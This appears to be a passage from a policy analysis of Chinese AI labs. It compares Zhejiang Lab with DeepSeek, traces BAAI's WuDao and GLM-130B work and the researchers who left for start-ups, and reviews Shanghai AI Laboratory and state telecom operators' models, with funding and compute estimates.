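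The lab's total budget is unknown. In 2023 the province provided 5.2 billion yuan for a group of large research platforms, including its provincial labs and a science corridor in western Hangzhou. The 2024 budget, summarized in 浙江日报 (2024), set aside 6.75 billion yuan (about $940 million) for a similar group. Neither source gives Zhejiang Lab's share, and the lab may also receive research grants from other parts of the budget.

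### Hiring outside the civil service scale

Zhejiang Lab tried to avoid the pay problem that theory predicts for public labs. Its deputy director, Yuan Jixin, told Qianjiang Evening News that it was China's first "mixed-ownership public institution", and that this structure would combine the security of a state body with more freedom. The lab offered market salaries, bonuses and help with school places, and it had more than 400 flats for recruits. They could join a leading scientist's team, propose a topic and build a small team around it, or apply for money to start a company.

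The lab planned to hire 500 people in 2018 and to have 2,000 highly qualified staff by 2022, more than half of them returning from abroad. By October 2020 it had over 1,500 people, according to Xinhua's *Zhejiang Lab launches key intelligent computing projects* (2020). Yicai Global reported that it had 2,200 employees when Wang Jian became director in July 2023. That total may include administrators and technicians, so the lab could have missed its target for highly qualified staff.

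A government can evidently staff a large AI lab in about six years if it is willing to pay outside the usual scale. The headcount doesn't show whether the lab hired people whom DeepSeek or Alibaba also wanted, or how long they stayed. Wang, a former executive at Alibaba and at Microsoft's research lab in Asia, is one senior hire from industry, and he was still running Zhejiang Lab three years after his appointment. But he took the job at 60, with an established reputation, and a 30-year-old researcher with a large private offer faces a different choice.

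### From many fields to computing in orbit

The lab's founding notice listed five fields, from computer networks and AI to information security and manufacturing, and set the goal of becoming a national laboratory. By 2021 the lab had made computing for science its central focus. Its director at the time, Zhu Shiqiang, presented a "digital reactor", a shared system that would supply computing power, data and algorithms to researchers in materials, crop breeding, drugs, astronomy and genetics. More than 20 companies in materials and drugs had joined, according to 陆 (2021).

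Part of the task was to make different kinds of chips work together. A program written for one chip often has to be rewritten for another, which wastes time and machines. In September 2022 the lab released results from more than ten projects, its largest release up to then. 浙江日报 (2022) described a platform called Zhijiang Yaoguang that was meant to schedule computing power and algorithms together.

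Under Wang, the lab's most visible project has been the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a planned network of 1,000 satellites that process data with AI models in orbit. Satellites collect far more data than they can transmit. *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (戴, 2026) cites the lab's engineers as saying that less than a tenth of the useful data reaches the ground. A model on board can discard a cloudy photograph, plan a retake, and send down only the result.

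The lab presented the project in November 2024, and the first 12 satellites launched on 14 May 2025. Two more followed on 24 July 2026. *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (汪, 2026) reports that one of the two tests a graphics chip from the Chinese company MetaX and a model that Zhejiang Lab developed to manage the satellite. By that launch, 20 AI models were running in orbit. Wang intends to reach 1,000 satellites by about 2032, which would require the partners to launch roughly 150 a year.

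*三体计算星座* (蒋 and colleagues, 2026), written by the lab's staff, describes a satellite that detected a fire in north-western China during routine imaging on 12 November 2025. On 6 February 2026, three satellites worked together to identify frozen bodies of water. These trials show that the whole process can work, from taking the picture to sending down an answer, but they don't measure how many fires the model misses.

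The same applies to the constellation's work in astronomy. Two satellites use X-ray detectors to look for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, very energetic flashes from distant space. According to 戴, processing in orbit cut the data sent to Earth from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, and identified bursts with 99% accuracy. For rare events, that figure needs more detail. If one signal in 1,000 were a real burst and the model classified 99% of both bursts and other signals correctly, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

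The constellation has far less computing power than the computers that train large models. The fastest of the first satellites can carry out 744 trillion operations a second. If that refers to 8-bit arithmetic, as such figures usually do, it is a little over a third of the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. The complete network would match about 500 H100s, or 0.25% of xAI's Colossus.

Wang isn't trying to match Colossus. He told reporters there was no hurry to decide what the constellation was for, because infrastructure is valuable for what it lets other people invent. He said nobody foresaw the refrigerator when electricity was new. The lab brings together space companies, chipmakers and universities and provides some of the models, but it doesn't build or own the satellites. Few companies would pay for a network with no agreed use, so public money may add something here. The lack of an agreed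 use also leaves the province without a clear way to tell whether the project has failed.

### DeepSeek's money, chips and aim

DeepSeek had a much narrower task. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his money with the hedge fund High-Flyer, set the company up in 2023. In May 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

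High-Flyer also gave the company an early supply of hardware. The hedge fund used AI for trading and reportedly had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. At the A100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 3,100 petaflops, three times the planned speed of Cloud Brain II at Peng Cheng Laboratory, one of China's best-equipped state labs.

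The table sets the two Hangzhou organisations side by side.

| | Zhejiang Lab | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2017, by the province with Zhejiang University and Alibaba | 2023, by Liang Wenfeng |
| Who chooses the head | The province | Liang, who holds the voting power |
| Source of money | Province, university and Alibaba; current shares unknown | High-Flyer; outside investors since June 2026 |
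| Yearly spending | Unknown | $300–500 million (estimate) |
| Staff | 2,200 in 2023 | Unknown |
| Chips on the ground | Unknown | About 10,000 A100s before the controls; current total unknown |
| Main aim | Computing and AI for science | More capable general models |
| Best-known results | Computing satellites, with 20 models in orbit | V3 (2024), R1 (2025), V4-Pro (2026) |
| Lag behind American models | Unknown | Roughly five to eight months for V4-Pro |

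### Differences other than ownership

On general AI models, DeepSeek is clearly ahead. The difficulty is to say why. The difference between their results can be written as

*D* = *o* + *m* + *c* + *s*

where *o* is the effect of ownership, *m* of the mission, *c* of the chips, and *s* of how someone chose the pair. A paired comparison measures *o* only if the other three are close to zero. Here there is one observation and four unknowns.

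The biggest problem with comparing the two labs is that they have different missions. Zhejiang Lab hasn't made a competitive general-purpose model its main goal, at least under Wang. Shi Junhui, who helps run its centre for earth and space science, wants models trained directly on scientific data, because language models learn from people's descriptions of science. A lab could succeed at that and still do badly on every test in which DeepSeek does well.

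The labs are also hard to compare because nobody outside Zhejiang Lab knows which chips it has. If it depends on newer Chinese chips, its engineers probably face some of the difficulties that Baidu had with Huawei's, whereas DeepSeek began with mature American hardware.

The choice of DeepSeek also biases the result. People compare it with Zhejiang Lab because it became famous, and Hangzhou has many private companies that didn't. If 1,000 start-ups each had a 0.1% chance of producing a leading model, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single state lab with the same ability as each start-up would have a 0.1% chance. The city would then probably have a successful private lab and an unsuccessful state one, even if ownership made no difference. A fairer test would compare Zhejiang Lab with a typical private company of its age and budget.

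It is doubtful whether the two labs even share a city. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* mentions in a note that DeepSeek's most important operations are probably in Beijing. If so, the labs would still share national laws and a national labour market, but any private developer in China could replace DeepSeek in the comparison.

DeepSeek came within months of the American frontier from inside China, so Chinese regulation, export controls and a shortage of trained people can't by themselves explain why a Chinese state lab has not. A lack of money probably can't either. DeepSeek spends an estimated 2 to 3.4 billion yuan a year, and Zhejiang province set aside 6.75 billion for its research platforms in 2024. The province could have paid for a lab of DeepSeek's size if it had been willing to give up much of its other research. Zhejiang Lab's record doesn't show whether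 the province could have run one.

### Who deserves credit for DeepSeek

Some analysts think the state contributed to DeepSeek without owning it. The Jamestown Foundation argues that decades of support from the province, city and districts underlie the success of DeepSeek and five other local technology companies. Its examples include Project Eagle, a programme that Hangzhou began in 2010 to fund young technology firms, and the city's support for basic AI research from 2019.

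However, the specific benefits the Jamestown Foundation describes went to other companies. Unitree, a robot maker, was one of the 1,000 firms in Project Eagle's first round. Game Science, a video game developer, is based in a district that offered companies like it up to three years of free or cheaper rent. The article mentions no comparable benefit for DeepSeek. It also dates DeepSeek's founding to 2019, the year the city's AI funding began, although Liang founded the company in 2023.

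The Diplomat, by contrast, gives most of the credit to local governments rather than Beijing. It argues that Hangzhou offered land, tax breaks and good universities to a very large number of start-ups and accepted that most would fail, because one success like DeepSeek would be enough. Shenzhen, in this account, reserved more of its scarce land for giants such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD, which left less room for new firms. The argument is strongest on universities. Liang studied at Zhejiang's leading university, and DeepSeek's core staff all graduated from top Chinese universities, which are mostly public.

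Universities help explain why China has good AI researchers, but they are a weaker explanation for why DeepSeek appeared in Hangzhou. Other leading developers grew in other cities, Moonshot and Zhipu in Beijing and MiniMax in Shanghai. If several cities with different policies produced strong labs, Hangzhou's rent subsidies were probably not essential.

Groenewegen-Lau, who has criticized government investment funds, disagrees and argues that DeepSeek's success hides weaknesses in China's state-led system. DeepSeek's funding history supports him on one point. The company took no outside investment before June 2026, so V3, R1 and V4-Pro all came out before any state fund could have bought a share. Officials were also slow to pay attention to DeepSeek. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Premier Li Qiang visited Zhejiang Lab at the end of 2024 and did not meet Liang until the following month.

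Both sides can be partly right. The state trained many of the people and may have made Hangzhou a cheaper place to start a company, but it didn't choose DeepSeek's projects, buy its first chips or decide what to do when an experiment failed. A government that nationalised a developer would take on those tasks. The Diplomat credits Hangzhou with backing many companies instead of picking one, which may even be an argument against nationalisation.

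### State investors in 2026

DeepSeek reportedly ended its independence from state money in 2026, when it raised its first funding round. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip fund known as the Big Fund, had been rumoured to be the lead investor, but Jiang reports that Liang led the round, with about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. The round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Tech Buzz China reports that a national investment fund put in roughly 1 billion yuan, which would be 2% of the round and about 0.25% of the company.

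The second round, in the autumn, brought in more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* described some of the investors as among China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to company records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. State-owned China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities, a broker whose largest shareholder is a state-owned group, each supplied about 7.7% of the money. China Telecom, also state-owned, supplied less.

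China Mobile's indirect stake in DeepSeek is therefore about 1.3% (7.7% of 17.3%). Citic's is the same, and China Telecom's is at most about 1.2%, because it ranked below an investor that supplied 7.2% of the round. Together the three own less than 4%. Other investors may also manage some state money, but even if every investor in the second round were a state body, their combined stake would be only 17.3%.

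DeepSeek is still a private developer on these figures. Formal ownership may understate the government's influence, since Chinese officials can put pressure on a company even if the state owns none of it. But that is true of every private developer in China, and it was true of DeepSeek before 2026. Calling DeepSeek private would be wrong if state investors gained the right to choose its head or its projects.

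The new money also makes it more expensive to compete with DeepSeek. Zhejiang could once have afforded to match the company's yearly spending, but it would now struggle to match its fundraising. The second round reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, while all levels of government in the province together spent 78.7 billion on science and technology in 2023.

DeepSeek plans to spend the money on training, computing power and recruitment, and is building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). An industry analyst quoted in the article believed that the models DeepSeek was training had already passed 2 trillion parameters, three times as many as V3. State-owned companies will have paid for a small part of any model trained at that data centre, so DeepSeek's earlier models are better evidence of what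 a private lab in China can do without state investors.

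## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Zhejiang Lab and DeepSeek were hard to compare because they had different goals. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did set out to build large general-purpose models, and in June 2021 it announced one with 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any other model at the time. Researchers from that project now lead some of China's best-known AI start-ups. Following these researchers from a state-backed project into private companies avoids some of the differences that complicated the Hangzhou comparison.

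### A small academy with borrowed researchers

China's leaders began to pay close attention to AI in 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). That year's national plan aimed to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. It also called for cutting-edge research, which *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes as historically not a Chinese strength. For this research, the government chose regional labs with money from rich cities over a few national labs (The Diplomat, 2023). Beijing's academy, founded in 2018, was one of these regional labs.

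Much of the academy's early effort went into paying researchers who already had jobs at universities. It planned to support 300 leading AI scientists over three years, each with more than 500,000 yuan ($74,800) a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). They could work on anything except the topics on an unpublished list. DigiChina counted 65 scholars by January 2020, of whom only four worked in the private sector.

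Paying all 300 at once would have cost at least 150 million yuan (about $22 million) a year. The academy had other costs, including computing, but the scheme was a cheap way to buy part of a good professor's time.

The drawback of letting scholars choose their own topics is that they may not choose the same one. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, this freedom suits early research but not the completion of a large project. The academy's early output looks like that of a research funder. In its first three years it helped publish more than 1,470 papers and filed 78 Chinese patent applications, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Many of those papers would probably have appeared anyway, since the scholars already had university posts.

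The pressure to publish also caused the academy's worst embarrassment. In April 2022, readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in its 200-page review of research on large models. The review had almost 100 co-authors, and journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the work to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week to write a section. Ding and Xiao took the incident as a sign that the academy might have trouble coordinating so many collaborators and checking their work.

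### What 1.75 trillion parameters meant

The academy ran its large-model project, WuDao, differently from the scholars programme. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led a team of more than 100 people with one goal. The project officially began in autumn 2020, and the academy released a first set of models in March 2021 and WuDao 2.0 that June. In an interview reproduced in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (Thompson, 2022), Tang said the researchers worked 12 to 14 hours a day. This is some evidence that a public project can attract highly motivated people, at least for a year or two.

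WuDao 2.0's largest model had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* said the model could apparently do everything GPT-3 could do and more. But the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, so its parameter count isn't directly comparable to GPT-3's.

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative versions, called experts, of some of its layers. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only one or a few of them, so the model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Ordinary models, called dense models, have no router.

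The team's later account, Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B*, describes how it made the largest WuDao model. The researchers took a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters and extended it with 480 experts. Suppose that each expert was the same size as the part of the dense model it replaced. If *a* is the number of shared parameters and *e* the number in one expert, both in billions, then

*a* + *e* = 4.8

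*a* + 480*e* = 1,750

The solution is *e* ≈ 3.6 and *a* ≈ 1.2. A token sent to one expert would use 4.8 billion parameters, and a token sent to two would use about 8.4 billion. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. So although WuDao had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, it did 21 to 36 times less arithmetic per token.

Adding experts can still improve a model, but Tang's own team wrote that mixture-of-experts models perform worse than dense models of the same size, so the team chose a dense design for its next model.

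WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models, though news coverage also treated it as a single system that could write text, draw pictures and predict protein shapes. The table lists the models that Ding and Xiao identify.

| Model | Main use | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-2 | Chinese and English text | 11 billion; 198 billion in a mixture-of-experts version | Not given |
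| WenLan 2.0 | Matching pictures with text | 5.3 billion | 9.0 × 10²¹ |
| CogView | Drawing pictures from text | 4 billion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| M6, with Alibaba | Pictures and text | 100 billion, mixture of experts | Not given |

CogView has the highest known training compute in the table, at less than 9% of GPT-3's. No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so its compute is unknown.

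Tang said that the team never compared WuDao with GPT-3, because it couldn't get access to OpenAI's model. The team did compare CogView with OpenAI's picture generator, DALL-E, and reported better results on a standard set of images. Parts of WuDao may have matched the best models in the world in 2021, but no similar comparison supported the claim that the largest model was better than GPT-3.

### What became of the largest model

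The 1.75-trillion-parameter model was too big for most people to use. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 3.5 terabytes, so holding it in memory would take at least 88 Nvidia A100 chips with 40 gigabytes each. Tang said hosting it for the public was too expensive, and that partner companies had taken copies on hard disks. The project had formed an association with more than 30 large companies and released over 20 smaller models.

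The team could have gone on making larger models. Tang said that in June 2021 it had run a model with 100 trillion parameters on a Sunway supercomputer, but had stopped long before training was complete. The aim was only to show that it could be done. In April 2022 the academy, Tsinghua, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab followed with BaGuaLu, which had 14.5 trillion parameters and software that could handle up to 174 trillion. These were achievements in supercomputing, but a model that has barely begun training can't give useful answers.

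WuDao's software was more useful than its largest model. Tang explained in Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* that when the project started, the only suitable system for training a mixture of experts at that scale depended on Google's chips and software. His colleagues wrote a free alternative, FastMoE, that ran on ordinary graphics chips. Tsinghua University says it was 47 times faster than a simple version written with the same standard tools. Many leading Chinese models now use a mixture of experts, though their developers may have learned the method from Google's papers rather than from WuDao.

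The other lasting result was GLM, short for General Language Model. GLM combines next-token prediction with an older training method, filling in missing words. The software removes whole phrases from a text at random, and the model must reconstruct each phrase one token at a time. Tang's group hoped that a single model trained this way would be good at both understanding and writing text.

### A start-up pays for the successor

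In December 2021, Tang's group at Tsinghua decided to train a dense GLM with 130 billion parameters and let anyone download it. They wrote that no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project and give the model away. The academy, where Tang still held a post, was presumably among the unwilling organisations.

A small donation of chips let them begin tests in January 2022. They found that training a model of this size was very different from training one with 10 billion parameters. Machines failed at random, the software used more memory than expected, and the corrections to the parameters sometimes became so large that training collapsed. In March they were still short of chips and were adapting their code to four kinds of hardware, including Huawei's Ascend and the Sunway supercomputer.

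The offer that saved the project came on 26 April from Zhipu, a private start-up. It provided 96 servers with eight A100 chips each, and training began ten days later. By 3 July, GLM-130B had gone through 400 billion tokens. The usual formula gives

*C* ≈ 6 × (1.3 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations

This is almost exactly the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Ding and Xiao give only 4.6 × 10²², apparently because they counted 96 chips instead of 96 servers. Multiplying their figure by eight gives 3.7 × 10²³, which is close to the formula's result.

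GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, about one percentage point above GPT-3. It also did much better on Chinese tests than Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters. GLM-130B came out in August 2022, just over two years after GPT-3's release in May 2020. The group had reached GPT-3's level with a model that fitted on one server, after the academy had spent a year concentrating on much larger models.

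It would be unfair to say the academy spent its money badly, because putting model size before training was a common mistake in 2021, and without WuDao the researchers might have made it later at Zhipu's expense. But although the academy had the team and the idea for GLM, a company paid to train the first version at GPT-3's scale.

### The people who went to companies

Tang co-founded Zhipu, which grew out of his research group at Tsinghua. The credits for GLM-130B list him as project leader, with posts at Tsinghua and the academy. They list six other contributors as Zhipu employees, including Peng Zhang, the company's chief executive. Zhipu still uses the GLM name for its models, including GLM-5.2, which was months behind the most advanced American models.

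Zhilin Yang also took part in this work. He co-wrote the papers on GLM and FastMoE, and two papers on P-tuning, a way to adapt a trained model to new tasks with little computation. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption* (Jiang, 2024) reports that a number of other WuDao researchers lead start-ups.

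The academy had published most of the code, so these researchers didn't need to take secrets with them. But they also knew from experience how to keep hundreds of chips working for two months and which errors mattered, and competitors couldn't download that experience. GLM-130B's developers spent about four months learning this before their main training run started. A company that hires such people can skip part of that process, and the lab they leave has to train replacements.

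The academy had China's leading large-model project in 2021, but by 2026 the strongest models with roots in that project belonged to Zhipu and Moonshot. The GLM-130B account points to computing power, rather than salaries, as the main problem. A start-up could raise money for more chips by promising investors a product, whereas the academy would have had to ask the city. The history can also be read as the academy losing its best people, as theory predicts for a public lab that can't match private offers.

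The more favourable reading is that the academy (BAAI) did its job. Under the city's founding plan, it was to find and train outstanding researchers and strengthen cooperation with companies. BAAI describes its own purpose as making Beijing a centre of AI innovation. By those standards, having two leading private developers in the same city would count as a success, and the money spent on WuDao would be a cheap subsidy to them.

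The favourable reading fits the academy's instructions better. Many of the people it "lost" had never worked only for the academy, and it could hardly expect to keep professors borrowed from universities when they started companies. Wikipedia's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* puts the academy's staff at about 100 in 2023, fewer than had worked on WuDao alone, because much of the WuDao team came from universities.

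It is less clear how much credit the academy deserves for those companies. Tang said he was at Tsinghua in 2018, before WuDao existed, when he first had the idea of training a model on all the world's data, and Zhipu was founded in 2019. A good test would compare WuDao's researchers with equally accomplished colleagues at Tsinghua who didn't take part. If both groups founded companies at the same rate, the university would deserve most of the credit.

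Even on the favourable reading, though, the academy's record is discouraging for governments that want their own frontier lab to compete with private developers. Such a lab needs its team to stay for the second and third models. The academy provides no example of that, but it also never seriously tried to prevent its researchers from leaving.

### Search tools, robots and heart scans

After WuDao, the academy put more effort into tools that other developers could use. The best known is BGE, a family of text-embedding models. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A program can then measure how close two vectors **a** and **b** are:

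similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question has the vector (3, 4) and a document has (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A document with the vector (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, so a search engine would rank it lower. Companies use these scores to find relevant documents for a chatbot to read before it answers.

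By June 2024, users had downloaded the academy's open models more than 47 million times, according to Jiang. The article compares this with 1.2 million downloads for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison favours the academy, because Llama 3 had been out for only two months and small models tend to be downloaded more. Even so, 47 million downloads show that people use the academy's models, which counts against the prediction that public labs produce papers and little else.

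An embedding model is also a sensible product for a lab of this size because it needs far less computing power than a chatbot, and thousands of companies can build on the same one. The academy has made other shared resources, such as WuDaoCorpora, a dataset with 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text.

The academy has since moved towards AI for the physical world. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, thinks the next important type of AI will be the world model, which predicts what will happen to objects instead of which word comes next. A robot with a good world model would predict that a cup pushed off a table will fall. The academy's Emu3.5, a 2025 model that handles text, pictures and video, was a step in this direction, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

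In June 2026 the academy released Physis-v0.1, a model that converts video, depth measurements, three-dimensional shapes and touch into a common description of a physical scene, then predicts how the scene will change. It covers more than 50 kinds of complex physical scene, according to Zheng, but the work is at an early stage, as the version number suggests. Wang told reporters that researchers might be stuck on one problem for three to five years, or might suddenly break through.

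Few companies would accept that timetable, so this may be a case in which long-term public funding is useful. But the timetable also makes it hard for the city to tell a slow project from a bad one while the field lacks good tests. Wang himself listed this lack as one of the field's main problems and called for a shared benchmark based on predicting the next physical state.

Some of the academy's other work is easier to check. It developed its heart-scan agent with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, and Wang said the agent's diagnoses were as accurate as those of the hospital's top heart specialists. If the agent is as accurate at smaller hospitals, patients there would benefit. Another agent imitates an attacker and looks for ways AI systems could help someone design harmful proteins. This work is closer to that of Britain's AI Security Institute than to Zhipu's.

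Political support for the academy has remained strong. Premier Li Qiang visited in March 2024, and Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at its 2025 conference (Beijing Daily, *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks*, 2025). Two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, addressed the 2026 conference (闫, *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, 2026). The academy evidently still brings important people together, which was one of its original tasks.

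### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's government supported the creation of Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020. The Diplomat describes the lab's task as developing a platform for general AI that would leapfrog existing ones. That task challenges companies more directly than the Beijing academy's scholars programme does. The lab has since released a family of models called Intern.

Like other Chinese state labs, Shanghai AI Laboratory often works with partners. It had partners on InternVL2.5-78B, a model that processes images and text, so that model is weak evidence of what the lab could do alone.

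The lab has more distinctive roles in testing and standards. It runs OpenCompass, a set of tools and rankings for comparing language models. In July 2023 it also began leading the national standards group for large models, whose members include China Mobile. The companies in the group therefore had to work under a state lab that makes its own models.

A good reason to give a public body this job is that competing companies would each prefer a standard that suited their own model, and their rivals would be slow to trust it. Whoever writes the test can change which model wins by changing how much each subject counts. In an invented example, model A scores 90 for Chinese and 60 for mathematics, while model B scores 70 and 80. If both subjects count equally, the models tie at 75. If Chinese counts for 80% of the total, A wins by 84 to 72, and if mathematics counts for 80%, B wins by 78 to 66.

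Shanghai AI Laboratory is not fully neutral either, because its Intern models are scored on the same kinds of test. The lab could weight the tests in a way that favours its models without anyone intending to cheat. Outsiders can check this if the lab publishes its methods and they can run the tests themselves. The problem would be smaller if the standards body built no models, which is the separation of tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

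The lab also studies the safety of advanced AI and cooperates with foreign researchers, so it does some of the work that Britain gives to the AI Security Institute. China has spread this work across several organisations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the new China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal step for the country's oversight of frontier AI, but expects it to face substantial obstacles at home. A lab like Shanghai's has a practical advantage in safety research because its researchers have trained large models themselves and know where the weaknesses are likely to be.

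### Labs that help companies compete

The broadest assessment of these labs is *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. *Full Stack* examines Chinese support for AI from chips to applications, and concludes that private technology companies drive most of the country's progress but that the state has made them more competitive by supporting research, talent and computing. In a newsletter about the work, *China's AI industrial policy*, Chan picks out the state labs founded by cities as important for basic research, technical standards and training people.

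The histories of the two labs fit this assessment well. WuDao gave future founders experience with large models, BGE gave developers a free tool, and Shanghai AI Laboratory helps write the standards. RAND also lists three problems that Chinese state support can help solve: the shortage of skilled people, the supply of domestic chips, and energy for data centres.

Chan and colleagues don't think all of the spending works. They criticise China's allocation of AI chips to companies as inefficient, and they expect export controls to keep computing power scarce even with massive state support. Tang had said in his interview that a break with the United States would at least delay Chinese research because China lacked powerful chips.

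The RAND assessment covers China's whole AI industry, so it can't show how much slower Zhipu or Moonshot would have grown without the academy. Its conclusion also depends on private companies being there to hire the people and use the tools. Beijing's public money was productive largely because researchers could take what they had learned to a company that would pay for the next training run. If the government had owned every developer, it would have had to fund GLM-130B itself.

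## China's state-owned companies as developers of language models

State-owned companies can fund training runs with revenue from customers, whereas institutes such as the Beijing academy and Peng Cheng Laboratory depend much more on public budgets and partners. This difference in funding shows in the scale of training. In 2024, China Telecom released a language model that took nearly 300 times as much computation to train as Peng Cheng Laboratory's best-documented recent model.

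### Revenue, customers and a political owner

China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are the country's three main telecom operators. They sell phone, internet and cloud services and run their own data centres, so they already have many of the buildings, engineers and customers that an AI developer needs. *Operator Best Practices AI Large Model Empowering Verticals Use Cases* (2025), a collection from the industry's trade body, GSMA, covers the use of operators' models in factories, hospitals, schools, public services and customer support.

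The three belong to a group of large companies that the national government controls. The group had total assets of more than 95 trillion yuan ($13.7 trillion) in 2025, according to *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026). Much of that is in assets like power grids, oil fields and phone networks, so the total is a poor guide to what the companies could spend on AI.

These firms also answer to the Communist Party, which chooses the top managers of the largest ones. The government limits executives' pay and each firm's total wage bill. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, argue that party control over companies has deepened and that politics may be making their economic decisions worse. They also find that the government increasingly issues mandates instead of spending its own money, which moves the cost of industrial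 policy onto companies, where it is hard to measure. If a telecom operator trains a model partly to please officials, the cost won't appear in any ministry's budget.

### What the government has asked for

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, or SASAC, supervises the central state firms. In 2025 it told them to make AI a priority in their plans for 2026–30, spend more on it and recruit more specialists. 郑 reports that the government wanted them to supply computing power, find uses for AI across the economy and organise whole industries around it.

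SASAC's chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, repeated the message in February 2026. He told the firms to raise their "political stance", make breakthroughs in large language models and turn research samples into industrial products (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2026). At the same meeting, the firms were also urged to invest more in computing power and use AI in ways that fit their main businesses, according to China Daily. In May, *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts* (Ren, 2026) reported another call for faster adoption, this time according to each firm's conditions.

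Developing language models is only one of the things SASAC asks of state-owned companies. It has been more specific about how they should use AI, and set out a first batch of 40 priority applications in August 2025, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025). A telecom operator could do nearly everything SASAC asks and still have a mediocre model of its own. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem of having several goals. It may be worse for a state-owned operator than for an institute, because the operator also has to run a phone network.

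SASAC has tried to let state-owned companies take more risks. In June 2025 its deputy head, Li Zhen, said that projects in new industries should have longer evaluation cycles and could have a period in which losses don't count against them, as 杨 reports. He also warned firms against blind competition. The exemption gives researchers time, but it could further soften budget constraints unless someone eventually closes the weak projects.

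### TeleChat, Jiutian and Yuanjing

China Telecom's research institute, TeleAI, has described its models in some detail. The *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024) introduced the first family, with up to 12 billion parameters. A few months later, TeleAI and the Beijing academy built a larger model together, training it on Nvidia's A800 chips (Li, Yao and colleagues, *Tele-FLM Technical Report*, 2024). *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers the second generation of TeleChat, and *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers the third. The compute estimates in the table use the usual formula, counting only active parameters for TeleChat3.

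| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat | January 2024 | up to 12 billion | 3 trillion | 640 Nvidia A100s | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Tele-FLM | April 2024 | 52 billion | 2 trillion | 896 Nvidia A800s | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| TeleChat2-115B | 2024 | 115 billion | 10 trillion | about 8,000 Ascends | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| TeleChat3-105B | January 2026 | 105 billion, 4.7 billion active | 15 trillion | Ascends, number unknown | 4.2 × 10²³ |
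| Largest TeleChat3 | December 2025 | 1.1 trillion, mixture of experts | Unknown | 8,192 Ascends | Unknown |

Training TeleChat2-115B was a serious effort, using more than 60% of the estimated compute of Huawei's Pangu Ultra. TeleChat3-105B has almost as many total parameters but took about a sixteenth as much compute, only a third more than GPT-3 in 2020. China Telecom may have put more into the 1.1-trillion-parameter version, but Liu and colleagues describe how they trained it without reporting any benchmark scores.

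China Mobile's models are called Jiutian, and China Unicom's are called Yuanjing. Their size, training data and chips are much less clear, and most of the evidence about them concerns products. At a 2026 trade fair, China Mobile displayed MoMA, a platform that brings many AI models together, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Key take-aways*. China Telecom showed an AI agent at the same event.

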